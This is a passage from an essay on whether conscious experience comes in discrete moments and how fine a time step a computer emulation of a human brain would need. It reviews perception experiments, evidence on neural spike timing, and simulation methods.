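
Herzog and colleagues reply that a continuous delay would not explain fusion. If the brain kept blending new signals with old ones, people should see the earlier vernier, then a mixture, then the later vernier, but they see one vernier that does not change. A single delay also cannot be both long enough to fuse verniers for 400 milliseconds and short enough to preserve the 3-millisecond differences that produce apparent motion. This is a good objection to a buffer that averages everything over the same period, but a continuous theory could have the brain process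 different features over different periods.

Tomer Fekete and colleagues make a broader case for continuous perception in *In the interest of saving time* (2018). They argue that the findings behind the two-stage model are equally compatible with a continuous account. They also conclude that human neural networks could not switch percepts as fast as our experience would require if perception were discrete. A large population of neurons takes time to change from one pattern of activity to another, and if these changes overlap, there are no separate updates. They base their conclusion on limits of this kind and on recordings from the brains of awake monkeys.

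Herzog and colleagues explain the apparent smoothness of experience differently, arguing that people cannot notice gaps finer than their perceptual resolution, just as a line of ink looks unbroken although it consists of atoms. The comparison is not very convincing for updates 400 milliseconds apart, since people notice much smaller differences in timing. A better answer within their model would be that smoothness is another label, so each percept would represent its object as moving smoothly, however abruptly one percept replaced another.

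The psychologist Peter White reviewed the wider family of discrete theories in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?* (2018). He finds no consistent support for any proposed frame length, though he does not regard the idea as refuted. Perception adapts to competing demands, which fixed-length frames would make difficult. Something would also have to set the boundaries between frames, link each frame to the next, and store information that arrives while a frame is still open.

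The two-stage model has no regular frames, so it avoids the problem of flexibility, but it needs the store. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues wrote a computer model of their results in which "memory boxes" hold information about each line until the window ends. The model fits the data, which shows that the idea is workable, but the brain may do something else.

Older evidence for discrete frames is also inconclusive. A turning wheel can seem to turn backwards even in continuous light, as wheels do in films, which could mean that the brain also takes snapshots. It could equally mean that signals for the two directions compete and the wrong one sometimes prevails. Fleming and Michel have argued from postdiction that conscious vision is slow, but Joost de Jong, in *Conscious vision*, replies that they misinterpret the effects and adopt too discrete and serial a model of consciousness.

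### Whether a percept has an exact time

Dennett and Kinsbourne think both sides are looking for something that does not exist. In *Time and the Observer* (1992), they compare two explanations of the colour phi illusion. The brain might wait for the second disc, infer that one disc moved and changed colour, and only then produce an experience. They call this Stalinesque, after show trials in which officials staged the evidence before the public saw it. Alternatively, observers might experience two stationary discs but forget them almost at once, as a false memory of movement replaces them. They call this Orwellian, after the officials in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* who rewrite old newspapers.

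On either explanation, observers will sincerely report that they saw one disc move and change colour. They cannot tell by introspection which explanation is right, because an experience that left no memory seems the same afterwards as one that never happened. More detailed brain recordings might not help either, since supporters of both explanations could agree about when each signal reached each part of the brain and disagree only about which signals were conscious. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that there is no further fact to find, because there is no Cartesian Theater and different parts of the brain settle different questions at different times.

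They also distinguish when the brain represents an event from when it represents the event as happening. A historian can write about 1939 before writing about 1914 without confusing the order of the wars. Similarly, the brain could represent the disc's arrival before or after it represents the disc turning green halfway across.

This is a serious problem for the inference from the TMS experiment. Separate traces of the verniers survive for 420 milliseconds, but the observer could still have briefly experienced the earlier vernier at, say, 150 milliseconds and then forgotten it. Sequential metacontrast has the same weakness, because in the longer displays observers answered at the end of each trial. The shifts could have merged before they became conscious or afterwards in memory.

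Dennett and Kinsbourne's stronger conclusion, that there is no fact of the matter, depends on their view that there could be nothing more to consciousness than what the brain represents and what those representations do. Someone who rejects this view can say that the fact exists but nobody yet knows how to detect it. If scientists agreed on which kind of brain event makes a content conscious, they could check whether that event happened before the second disc appeared.

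### How long brain activity tracks a steady picture

Two leading theories do specify such events. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a content becomes conscious when activity suddenly spreads through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and makes the content available to the rest of the brain. Supporters of the theory expected a burst of prefrontal activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared and another after it disappeared, with almost none in between, even though the person would still be seeing the picture. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself. Supporters of this theory expected activity at the back of the cortex to last as long as the experience.

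The Cogitate Consortium brought supporters of both theories together with neutral researchers, and they agreed in advance what would count against each theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The best evidence on timing came from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

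Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture. Twelve of these responded to all kinds of picture and lay mainly in early visual areas, and most of the others responded more strongly to faces. Even among the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only 8 recorded sustained activity. Still, the researchers could tell with more than 95% accuracy from the combined activity at the back of the brain whether a patient was looking at a face or an object, and they could do so for roughly as long as the picture stayed on the screen. Prefrontal activity allowed about 70% accuracy, and only for a few tenths of a second.

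None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the two bursts that workspace theorists had predicted. Many responded when the picture appeared, but a search with looser criteria found only one that also responded when the picture disappeared, and both of its responses came earlier than predicted. Integrated information theory's prediction about duration held, but the areas at the back of the brain did not stay synchronised as its supporters had expected. Information about which way a face was pointing also faded after half a second, although the face stayed in view for longer. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that the results did not fully support either theory's central prediction, and notes that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data.

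Some brain activity therefore tracks a steady picture for at least a second and a half. But the person may not have a single experience of that length, because a series of shorter, similar experiences could involve the same activity. The activity might also reflect processing of the picture rather than consciousness of it, an objection that Ferrante and colleagues anticipate. And if workspace theorists are right, the length of a burst of activity is a poor guide to the length of an experience, because a brief update can begin an experience that lasts until the next update.

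### The specious present and the length of a thought

The specious present is the stretch of time that seems present all at once, as when one hears a short phrase of melody. James thought its core covered the last dozen seconds or less. He took the 12-second limit from experiments in which people listened to a series of clicks and judged whether another series was the same length. Wilhelm Wundt found that people could grasp 12 clicks as a group if they came 0.3 to 0.5 seconds apart, which gives 3.6 to 6 seconds. His student Dietze raised the number to 40 clicks, which lasted 12 seconds at the slowest suitable rate, but his listeners had to hear them as five groups of eight or eight groups of five.

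Grasping 40 clicks as a group looks more like good use of memory than a single experience that lasts 12 seconds. More recent estimates are usually lower. Pöppel proposed about three seconds, partly because people can reproduce the length of a sound accurately up to about that limit and tend to make longer sounds too short. People looking at an ambiguous drawing of a cube also tend to switch between its two interpretations about every three seconds. Neither finding shows directly how much time an experience covers, and an experience that covers three seconds need not last three seconds. Philosophers disagree about whether an experience of a melody has to last as long as the part of the melody that seems present.

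Meeker's original remark was about thoughts, which raise a separate problem. Herzog and colleagues give the example of the sentences "the mouse was broken" and "the mouse was dead". The first is about a computer mouse and the second about an animal, but the listener can't tell which until the last word. At 160 words a minute, a comfortable speed for a talk, each sentence takes a second and a half. Herzog and colleagues say that consciousness is delayed until the meaning is clear. This is plausible for the thought about a mouse, but much less so for the sound of the word "mouse", which listeners seem to hear as the speaker says it. A percept can therefore begin and end while a thought is still forming.

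Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, which gives some idea of how slowly people think. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. A fast typist hits ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. Finger speed does not seem to set this limit. One champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied it for about 5.5 seconds before he began to solve it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 12 bits a second.

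At 10 bits a second, a person can process half a bit in 50 milliseconds, too little for a single yes-or-no decision. In 400 milliseconds a person could choose among 16 options, and in two seconds among about a million, roughly what a game of Twenty Questions requires. A thought that involves choosing one of very many possibilities will usually take seconds.

But the rate does not determine how long each thought lasts. A person could process 10 bits in a second by making ten simple decisions or one complicated one. Perception can also be faster. Zheng and Meister list object recognition at 30 to 50 bits a second, or 15 to 25 bits for each object recognised in half a second. These figures all measure what people can do with information, but a glance at a landscape seems to contain far more than anyone could report. Zheng and Meister regard that impression of rich detail as an illusion. Even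 if they are right, a measure of behaviour cannot show where one experience ends and the next begins.

### What a longer moment does to the argument

If a conscious moment lasts as long as any of these longer intervals, it exceeds the computer's time step by even more. The table uses the same illustrative time step as before, a tenth of a millisecond.

| Interval | What it measures | Time steps it would contain |
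|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | Typical threshold for telling two flashes apart | 500 |
| 100–150 ms | Reach of many postdictive effects | 1,000–1,500 |
| 290–450 ms | Period over which vernier shifts merge | 2,900–4,500 |
| 420 ms | Time for which TMS can alter fusion | 4,200 |
| Up to 1.5 s | Longest picture that brain activity tracked | 15,000 |
| About 3 s | Specious present | 30,000 |

Going from 50 milliseconds to three seconds multiplies the number of states by 60. This adds little to the argument, because 500 states were already enough to spread an experience over many of them. More seriously, none of the intervals in the table is known to be the length of an experience. An experience that lasted only an instant would threaten the argument, and the two-stage model allows for one.

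If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, the edges of a conscious moment may also be so blurred that the argument has to account for it. The doubt about colour phi covers a few hundred milliseconds, so the uncertainty is as large as a percept that supposedly lasts 50 or 400 milliseconds. No count of 500 or 4,000 states could then be even approximately correct.

Meeker's narrower claim, that saying yes to the doctor (agreeing to have one's brain replaced by a computer) does not imply discrete observer moments, would still hold. If there is no fact about which tenth of a second contains an experience, there is probably none about which tenth of a millisecond does, and a one-to-one match between states and experiences would require such a fact.

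## Fast neural events within one conscious moment

The speed of neural events matters for a digital copy of the brain only if their exact timing affects what the person experiences. If only averages matter, the copy could leave out most of the detail.

### Fifty milliseconds in the cortex

Fifty milliseconds is still a convenient length for a moment, though it is not a measured duration. A signal in the cortex begins when the voltage across a neuron's membrane rises far enough to open sodium channels, which are pores that let charged sodium atoms into the cell. The inflow quickly raises the voltage further by opening more channels. The sodium channels then inactivate, which stops the inflow, while potassium flows out through other channels and the voltage falls again.

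This rise and fall, called a nerve impulse or spike, lasts a millisecond or more (Carr and MacLeod, 2010, *Microseconds Matter*). According to *Spike-Threshold Adaptation Predicted by Membrane Potential Dynamics In Vivo*, inactivation also takes on the order of a millisecond, but the voltage at which a neuron fires can adjust in about a quarter of that time.

The spike travels along the axon, the neuron's output fibre, to a synapse, where it releases a chemical that changes the voltage of the next neuron. *Extracellular detection of neuronal coupling* gives the delay at mammalian synapses as 0.15 to 0.5 milliseconds at body temperature. The next neuron adds up its inputs along its dendrites, the branches that receive them. The time this takes is less certain. In a computer model in *Inhibition as a Binary Switch for Excitatory Plasticity in Pyramidal Neurons*, the effect of one input decays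 with a time constant of 2 milliseconds. Dresp-Langley cites integration times for cortical neurons of up to roughly 10 milliseconds.

Signals take longer to reach distant areas. At an illustrative speed of 5 metres a second, an axon takes 20 milliseconds to carry a spike 10 centimetres. Signals take 50 or 60 milliseconds to get from the retina to the visual cortex, which includes the time to cross several synapses.

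| Event | Duration | Number that fit end to end into 50 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic delay | 0.15–0.5 ms | 100–333 |
| Adjustment of the firing threshold | About 0.25 ms | 200 |
| Inactivation of sodium channels | About 1 ms | 50 |
| One spike | About 1 ms | 50 |
| From one neuron's spike to the next neuron's spike | About 1.4 ms on average | 35 |
| Summation in the dendrites | About 2–10 ms | 5–25 |
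| Conduction over 10 cm at 5 m/s | 20 ms | 2.5 |
| Retina to visual cortex | 50–60 ms | Less than 1 |

No single neuron fires 50 times in 50 milliseconds. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (Tore, Monni and colleagues, 2026), a review of recent work on human neurons, gives a top average rate of 338 spikes a second, or about 17 in a moment. *Human voltage-gated Na+ and K+ channel properties underlie sustained fast AP signaling* (Wilbers, Metodieva and colleagues, 2023) reports that neurons that respond during tasks such as reading fire only 10 to 50 times a second. Such a neuron will usually fire between zero and three times in a moment.

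But Wilbers and colleagues note that one of these neurons can receive more than 30,000 inputs. If each input delivered one spike a second, 1,500 spikes would arrive within 50 milliseconds. Most of the fast activity in a moment therefore happens in parallel across many neurons, rather than as a long sequence in one.

### Spike times and firing rates

*Precise Spiking Motifs in Neurobiological and Neuromorphic Data* recounts how early physiologists found that a nerve fires faster the more a frog's muscle stretches. This is a rate code, in which only the number of spikes over some period carries information. A computer copy of a brain could move spikes within that period without changing the message if it used a rate code, but not if it used a timing code.

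Panzeri, Engel and Celotto (2026), in *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code*, compare two intervals to tell whether a neuron encodes information in the timing of its spikes or only in their number. The encoding window is the stretch of activity that contains all of a neuron's information about a stimulus. The encoding timescale is the coarsest resolution at which an experimenter can record the spikes without losing any of that information. If the timescale is shorter than the window, when spikes occur within the window carries information that a count would miss.

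One of their examples fits within a 50-millisecond moment. When an experimenter deflects one of a rat's whiskers, neurons in the touch area of the cortex carry information for 30 to 40 milliseconds about which whisker moved. Each neuron typically fires at most once in that time, so counting its spikes reveals little beyond whether it fired. Recovering all the information requires knowing the time of each spike to within 5 milliseconds. The whisker's position on the face does not change, so the spikes cannot simply be following changes in the stimulus.

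The precision varies between the senses. Panzeri and colleagues report that the encoding timescale in the first cortical areas to receive sensory signals is 2 to 5 milliseconds for touch, 5 to 10 for hearing, 10 to 100 for vision and smell, and more than 100 for taste. Neurons closer to the sense organs can be precise to less than a millisecond.

A timing code needs neurons that can fire at reproducible times. In 1995 Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same current into a cortical neuron. The spike times varied a lot from trial to trial when the current was constant, but were reproducible to about a millisecond when it fluctuated like the input a neuron receives in a living brain. Human neurons may be more precise than the rodent neurons used in most experiments. Wilbers and colleagues report that human cortical neurons can time their spikes to input that fluctuates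 at 1,000 cycles a second or more, compared with about 200 for rodent neurons.

None of this shows that the brain uses such precise timing. To test whether it does, experimenters applied electrical pulses to two nearby points in a rat's cortex and trained the rat to distinguish simultaneous pulses from slightly staggered ones. Rats could do this when the pulses were only 1 millisecond apart in the touch area, 3 in the auditory area and 15 in the visual area. They may not have noticed which pulse came first, because simultaneous pulses might simply have produced a stronger response. Either way, a shift of a few milliseconds changed the rat's behavior.

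Panzeri and colleagues also describe studies of whether animals use naturally occurring spike timing. In one experiment, animals judging textures were right more often on trials where the millisecond timing of their neurons' spikes matched the texture. Spike counts over tens of milliseconds predicted their success much less well. But in another study of the touch area, coarse firing rates matched behaviour better than precise spike times did. Most of this evidence is observational, so precise timing could accompany a correct judgement without causing it.

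Timing also affects learning. Experiments on pairs of connected neurons have found that a synapse tends to strengthen if its input arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, and to weaken if it arrives shortly after. The effect extends over some tens of milliseconds. If d is the time from the input to the receiving neuron's spike, a simple model gives:

- change in strength = +A × e^(−d/τ) if the input comes first (d > 0)
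- change in strength = −A × e^(d/τ) if it comes second (d < 0)

Here A is the largest possible change and τ, the time constant for the effect's fading, might be 20 milliseconds. At a gap of 1 millisecond, the change is 95% of A. Moving the input from 1 millisecond before the spike to 1 millisecond after it therefore changes the effect from nearly maximal strengthening to nearly maximal weakening. Real synapses may not switch so abruptly, but a rule that covers tens of milliseconds can still be sensitive to a timing error of 2 milliseconds.

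Such an error would hardly affect the current moment, because the synapse's new strength affects only later signals. But over weeks, a copied brain that often got the order wrong might learn different things from the original. It is unclear how much learning depends on this rule. *A spatial code for temporal information is necessary for efficient sensory learning* uses a model that learns from firing rates, and an earlier version of that model accurately reproduced how mice learn to tell sounds apart.

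### Variable spikes and unreliable synapses

When an experimenter repeats a stimulus, neurons in the visual cortex fire at different times on each trial. *Event-Based Computation for Touch Localization Based on Precise Spike Timing* explains that many researchers regard this variation as noise that the brain removes by averaging. If a person sees the same bar on every trial while the exact spike times differ, those exact times cannot be necessary for seeing the bar, so a copy of the brain could tolerate some differences in timing. But some of the variation may reflect attention or recent activity, and the person's experience may vary in ways they leave out when reporting "a bar".

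Michael Shadlen and William Newsome argued that precise timing should not survive in the cortex. In their model, a neuron receives so many inputs that its voltage varies at random until it reaches the firing threshold. The neuron therefore loses any pattern in the timing of its inputs and passes on only their firing rate. A neuron firing 20 times a second produces about one spike in 50 milliseconds, give or take one, which is too variable to give a good estimate of the rate. A hundred such neurons produce about 100 spikes, give or take ten, if their variations are independent. On this view, the brain can read a rate quickly by pooling many cells.

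*Neural synchrony in cortical networks* disputes the model's assumptions. If inputs arrived independently, the voltage would show only small fluctuations. Recordings from living animals show quiet periods broken by large, brief jumps, which suggests that many inputs arrive together. Averaging over neurons with correlated activity is also less reliable, because their errors do not cancel.

Synapses also add noise. According to *Presynaptic Acetylcholine Receptors Modulate the Time Course*, a spike at the junction between nerve and muscle releases packets of neurotransmitter at random times. At room temperature, release usually begins 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds after the spike and tails off over several more milliseconds. In the cortex, a spike may not release any neurotransmitter.

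Human synapses may be more reliable than those of rats. At one type of connection, Tore and colleagues report about six release sites in each active zone (the patch of membrane that releases the chemical), compared with 1.6 in rats. If each site had a 30% chance of releasing a packet, a synapse with one site would fail on 70% of spikes, but a synapse with six would fail on only about 12% (0.7⁶). Chance still affects which synapses respond to a given spike. The same person could have had the same kind of experience with different random outcomes, so a copy should not need to reproduce the exact outcomes the original brain would have had.

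Evidence that neural activity is noisy in one part of the brain does not rule out precise timing elsewhere. *Inhibition does not affect the timing code for vocalizations* reports that some neurons in a single area of the mouse midbrain distinguished calls mainly by their firing rate, while others did so by timing on the scale of a millisecond. Timing can also be more precise between neurons than within each one. In *Timing Precision in Population Coding of Natural Scenes*, Desbordes, Jin and colleagues (2008) recorded from several neurons on the route to the visual cortex during films of natural scenes. At low contrast, the timing of each neuron's spikes became less precise, but the precision of timing across neurons changed relatively little.

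### Locating a sound

Hearing is the clearest case of very fine timing affecting experience. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, and Carr and MacLeod put the useful range of time differences between the ears at about 600 microseconds (millionths of a second) for a human head. Listeners can detect far smaller differences. *Identification of the Smallest Perceivable Interaural Time Differences* (Thavam, 2018) reports an average threshold of 7.0 microseconds in nine trained listeners and 17.7 in 52 untrained ones. Sound travels about 2.4 millimetres in 7 microseconds. *Web-based psychoacoustics* reports a threshold of about 28 microseconds for a pure tone in an online test of 200 people.

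A difference of 7 microseconds is less than a hundredth of the length of a spike. The brain can detect it because spikes can arrive with a precision much finer than their duration. Neurons in the brainstem act as coincidence detectors, responding most strongly when signals from the two ears arrive together. Neurons that receive the signals with different delays respond most strongly to different time differences, so the time difference determines which neurons are active and how strongly.

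No single neuron needs to be accurate to 7 microseconds. If the arrival times of individual spikes vary independently by σ, the average of N spikes varies by only σ/√N. If σ is 100 microseconds, averaging 200 spikes would reduce the variation to about 7 microseconds. Thavam's best condition also used half a second of sound, as long as ten 50-millisecond moments, so listeners had time to pool information across moments. The threshold therefore does not show that they could detect the same difference within a single moment.

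Listeners hear the time difference between the ears as a location. When the difference is zero, a sound played through headphones seems to come from the middle of the head, and a larger difference moves it to one side. According to *Binaural Fusion and Listening Effort in Children Who Use Bilateral Cochlear Implants*, the movement stops at about 1,000 microseconds for clicks, and beyond that listeners can hear two separate sounds. Within the normal range, they do not hear one ear's signal and then the other's, and they cannot tell from the experience that a delay caused it.

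Fine timing matters less for some other hearing tasks. In *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, Saddler and McDermott (2024) trained artificial neural networks on simulated signals from the ear. Spikes in the auditory nerve can keep time with the individual vibrations of a sound, up to a limit. When the researchers lowered this limit in the simulation from 3,000 vibrations a second to 50, the average error in locating sounds rose by 6.4 degrees and accuracy at recognising voices fell by 10.5%, but word recognition fell by only 2.1%. Most of the increase in localisation error came from lowering the limit below 1,000 vibrations a second.

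These results may understate the effect on a person whose nerve signals suddenly lost their timing. Saddler and McDermott trained a separate set of networks for each limit, so each network could learn to use the signals it had as well as possible, but an adult brain has already learned to use the timing that its ears supply.

Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve directly, but they generally do not reproduce the fine timing of a normal ear. Many users who lost their hearing early in life cannot detect time differences between the ears at all. The devices' imprecise timing seems to be at least part of the reason, though these users' brains may also have missed a critical period for learning to detect such differences. In *Microsecond interaural time difference discrimination restored by cochlear implants after neonatal deafness* (2021), Rosskothen-Kuhl, Buck and colleagues gave precisely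 synchronised implants to adult rats that had been deaf since soon after birth. With training, the rats could use differences of about 50 microseconds, which is close to normal for the species.

### What a copy has to preserve

A person may hear a violin on the left for several seconds, but the brain locates it by comparing the sound's arrival times at the two ears, which differ by microseconds. The duration of an experience therefore sets no lower limit on the time scale of the mechanism behind it. Even if every thought lasted two seconds, a timing error of less than a millisecond in a computer copy of the brain could still put the violin in the wrong place. A steady experience also doesn't require steady neural activity. Panzeri and colleagues point out that neurons can repeat the same finely timed pattern over a much longer period, so the information stays constant even though the neurons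 fire intermittently.

A copy may not need to include every fast event. A device could measure the delay between the ears and send the appropriate signals to the rest of the brain, without imitating any of the brainstem's ion channels or spikes. The person would presumably hear the violin in the right place. The brainstem compares the signals from the two ears early in the auditory pathway, and precision declines at each synapse after that. This fits better with microsecond timing being a cause of the experience than part of it. If the brainstem's activity is itself part of the experience, however, the device might change that experience.

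Dresp-Langley's theory gives fast timing a more central role by treating a conscious state as a pattern of signals in short intervals. The length of these intervals depends on how accurately neurons can time their activity. A state of 300 milliseconds would contain 50 intervals of 6 milliseconds, and could carry 50 bits if a signal were either present or absent in each. If the theory is right, one experience consists of many fast events by definition. The timing accuracy of neurons limits how much such a code could carry, but does not show that the brain uses it.

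If microsecond timing matters only before signals reach the cortex, a copy of the cortex alone might need much less precision. At the encoding timescales Panzeri and colleagues report, 50 milliseconds would contain five to ten distinguishable intervals for hearing and at most five for vision. These timescales are how precisely an experimenter must measure spike times to learn about the stimulus. To produce the right spikes, a copy may have to simulate faster voltage changes, unless a simpler neuron model gives the same output.

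Thavam's trained listeners, who showed the finest timing in these experiments, still needed a difference 7,000 times as long as Meeker's billionth of a second.

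## How small a time step a simulated brain needs

How often a program must update a simulated brain depends on how it models a neuron. One of the simplest models, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, is enough to show why a time step as long as a conscious moment would fail. In this model, inputs raise the voltage across the neuron's membrane, and between inputs charge leaks away, so the voltage drifts back towards its resting value. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage returns to rest. If V is the voltage above rest, then below the threshold:

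τₘ × dV/dt = −V + R × I(t)

Here I(t) is the incoming current and R is the membrane's resistance. The membrane time constant, τₘ, is how long the voltage takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value if no input arrives. The model leaves out ion channels and the neuron's branching shape, so it needs only 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of a neuron's activity, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

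### Why 50 milliseconds is too long

Suppose that τₘ is 20 milliseconds and no input arrives. The equation gives the rate at which the voltage is falling at any instant. The simplest update rule, Euler's method, assumes that this rate stays the same for the whole time step Δt:

V(t + Δt) = V(t) × (1 − Δt/τₘ)

In fact the fall slows down as the voltage drops, and the exact result is:

V(t + Δt) = V(t) × e^(−Δt/τₘ)

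| Time step | Euler's method multiplies V by | Exact factor | Voltage left after 50 ms with Euler's method (exact value 8.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | −1.5 | 0.082 | −150% |
| 5 ms | 0.75 | 0.779 | 5.6% |
| 1 ms | 0.95 | 0.951 | 7.7% |
| 0.1 ms | 0.995 | 0.995 | 8.2% |

With a 50-millisecond step, a voltage 10 millivolts above rest jumps to 15 below, then to 22.5 above, and the swings keep growing. If the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest, the neuron fires at the second step without any input. The swings grow whenever the step is more than twice τₘ.

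A programmer can avoid the problem by using the exact formula, which works for a step of any length. This failure comes from the arithmetic, so it is not evidence that a copy of a brain needs short steps. The more serious problem is that a long step loses information about when inputs arrive.

Suppose a neuron has a τₘ of 10 milliseconds and a threshold of 1 unit, and receives two inputs that each raise its voltage by 0.6. If they arrive together, the voltage reaches 1.2 and the neuron fires. If they arrive 20 milliseconds apart, the first has decayed to 0.08 by the time the second arrives, so the voltage reaches only 0.68 and the neuron does not fire. A program that sorts inputs into 50-millisecond bins counts two inputs in the same bin in both cases, so it will get one of them wrong however exact its arithmetic is.

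This neuron fires only if the inputs arrive within 10 × ln 1.5, or about 4 milliseconds, of each other. A program that rounds arrival times to the nearest millisecond can misjudge pairs with gaps of roughly 3 to 5 milliseconds. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it will misjudge only pairs whose gaps are within about 0.1 milliseconds of the limit. How much these mistakes matter depends on whether the brain uses spike timing that precise, and the evidence suggests that some sensory areas do.

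Long steps also slow down signals between neurons. In a simple simulation, a spike computed in one step affects other neurons in the next. A real signal passes from one neuron to the next in about 1.4 milliseconds, so ten relays take 14 milliseconds in the brain. With 50-millisecond steps, they would take half a second. And if each neuron can fire only once per 50-millisecond step, none can exceed 20 spikes a second, while the fastest human neurons average 338.

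### Time steps in practice

Neuroscientists have simulated networks of neurons with time steps from 2 microseconds to a millisecond. The examples below come from the report *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). In them, a compartment is a piece of a neuron that the program treats as having the same voltage throughout.

| Simulation | Neurons | Time step | Steps in 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
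| Detailed cells of 14 types (2005) | 3,560 | 2 µs | 25,000 |
| Cells of the cerebellum (2000) | About 60,000 | 20 µs | 2,500 |
| Cells with 19 compartments (1992) | 1,200 | 50 µs | 1,000 |
| Cells with 5 compartments (2007) | 900 | 100 µs | 500 |
| Integrate-and-fire neurons (2007) | 12,500 | 100 µs | 500 |
| Simple spiking neurons (2007) | 8 million | 1 ms | 50 |

More detailed models tend to need shorter steps because they include faster processes. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, for example, calculates how sodium and potassium channels open and close during a spike, and some of these changes are much faster than the leak through the membrane. With Euler's method, the step must be less than about twice the shortest time constant in the model, or the voltage will swing out of control as in the first example. Dividing a neuron into smaller compartments also requires a shorter step, because charge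 evens out between them more quickly.

Other numerical methods stay stable with longer steps but need more calculation per step. A 2-microsecond step may therefore reflect the programmer's choice of method, so it is weak evidence that the timing of anything in the neuron matters to within 2 microseconds.

The choice of time step can also change how a model neuron behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues warn of this in the Izhikevich model, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons with only two variables. If a programmer tunes the model to match a real neuron at steps of a millisecond, it may no longer match at steps of a tenth of a millisecond. The model needs 10 to 40 operations per millisecond of activity with coarse steps, but hundreds or thousands with the fine steps that greater accuracy requires.

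These time steps suited particular experiments and the computers available at the time. A researcher studying how a network oscillates needs the simulation to reproduce the oscillations accurately, but doesn't need to know whether a person made of such neurons would have the same experiences.

### Levels of emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the time step needed to simulate a whole human brain at different levels of detail. They adapted the levels from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed at the workshop. Higher-numbered levels are more detailed.

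| Level | What the program represents | Steps per second | Steps in 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 100 | 5 |
| 4 | Spikes and the state of each synapse | 1,000 | 50 |
| 5 | Ion channels and voltages in compartments of each neuron | 10,000 | 500 |
| 6–8 | The same, with chemicals and then proteins | 10,000 | 500 |
| 9 | How protein complexes are distributed inside each cell | 1 million | 50,000 |
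| 10 | Single molecules | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ |

The two coarsest levels, which represent mental functions and whole brain regions, have no estimated step rate. The finest, level 11, represents quantum interactions and would need between 10¹³ and 10²⁰ steps a second.

Meeker's figure of a billion steps a second falls between levels 9 and 10. A program that represents neurons, or even the proteins inside them, would need at most a thousandth as many steps, while one that represents single molecules would need a million times as many.

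Most of the workshop's participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough, which implies 50 to 500 steps in 50 milliseconds. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought nothing coarser than level 4 could capture what is specific to one person's brain.

An informal poll is not strong evidence, and the step counts are estimates to the nearest power of ten. In *Randal Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Koene objects that the workshop did not produce a true roadmap. He says it concentrated on how to scan the brain's structure and neglected system identification, which means working out what an unknown system does. He considers this fundamental to determining how much detail a copy needs. For example, a scan might show exactly where every synapse is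 but not how far its timing can change before the neurons around it behave differently.

A time step too long to track single molecules is adequate only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour follows its own rules and can be predicted without tracking the smallest parts. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up and fades without following each atom, but they cannot predict turbulence in a fluid this way, because small eddies keep affecting large ones. Nobody knows at what level, if any, the brain's behaviour can be predicted without tracking smaller parts. Stimulating a single neuron can influence a sensory decision, so any such level is probably not far above that of neurons.

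In their 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues treat the detail that a faithful emulation needs as an open empirical question. They rank models by temporal resolution in four grades, from no concept of time to "microseconds or faster". They are more definite about level 10, the simulation of individual atoms. Such simulations usually cover picoseconds or nanoseconds of activity, and a few microseconds at most. A run of 5 microseconds would cover a ten-thousandth of a 50-millisecond moment, and ion channels often take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Zanichelli and colleagues expect these simulations to contribute only indirectly, by supplying numbers for coarser models.

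Marchal's hypothesis does not depend on how much computation the simulation needs. If experience depended on the motion of single molecules, the doctor's offer would be hopeless in practice, but one conscious moment would correspond to even more computed states.

Experiments cannot yet show which step is short enough, partly because the recordings are too slow. Methods that record most of an animal's neurons at once usually take between 1 and 30 readings a second. ZAPBench, one of the field's most advanced benchmarks, tests how well a model can use 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish to predict the next 30 seconds. The recordings contain one reading a second, so a model with a time step of one second could in principle do well. Fine electrodes can time spikes to a millisecond, but only in a small share of the brain's neurons.

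### Simulation without a fixed step

*Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* (Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes clock-driven simulations, which update all the neurons at regular steps, from event-driven ones. An event-driven program keeps a queue of future events, such as the arrival of a spike at a synapse, and jumps from each event to the next. This works well for integrate-and-fire neurons because an exact formula gives the voltage after any interval. If a neuron with membrane time constant τₘ receives inputs at 3.2 and 41.7 milliseconds, the program multiplies the voltage left by the first input by e^(−38.5/τₘ), adds the second input and checks the threshold, without computing any states in between.

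Such a program has no time step in the usual sense, but it may not do less work. Suppose that a neuron has 10,000 synapses and each receives one spike a second. An input then arrives every 0.1 milliseconds on average, so the program must update the neuron about 500 times in 50 milliseconds, as often as a clock-driven program with a 0.1-millisecond step. Event-driven simulation saves more work when inputs are rare. It is harder to apply to models like Hodgkin-Huxley, which have no simple formula for calculating the neuron's state at the next input.

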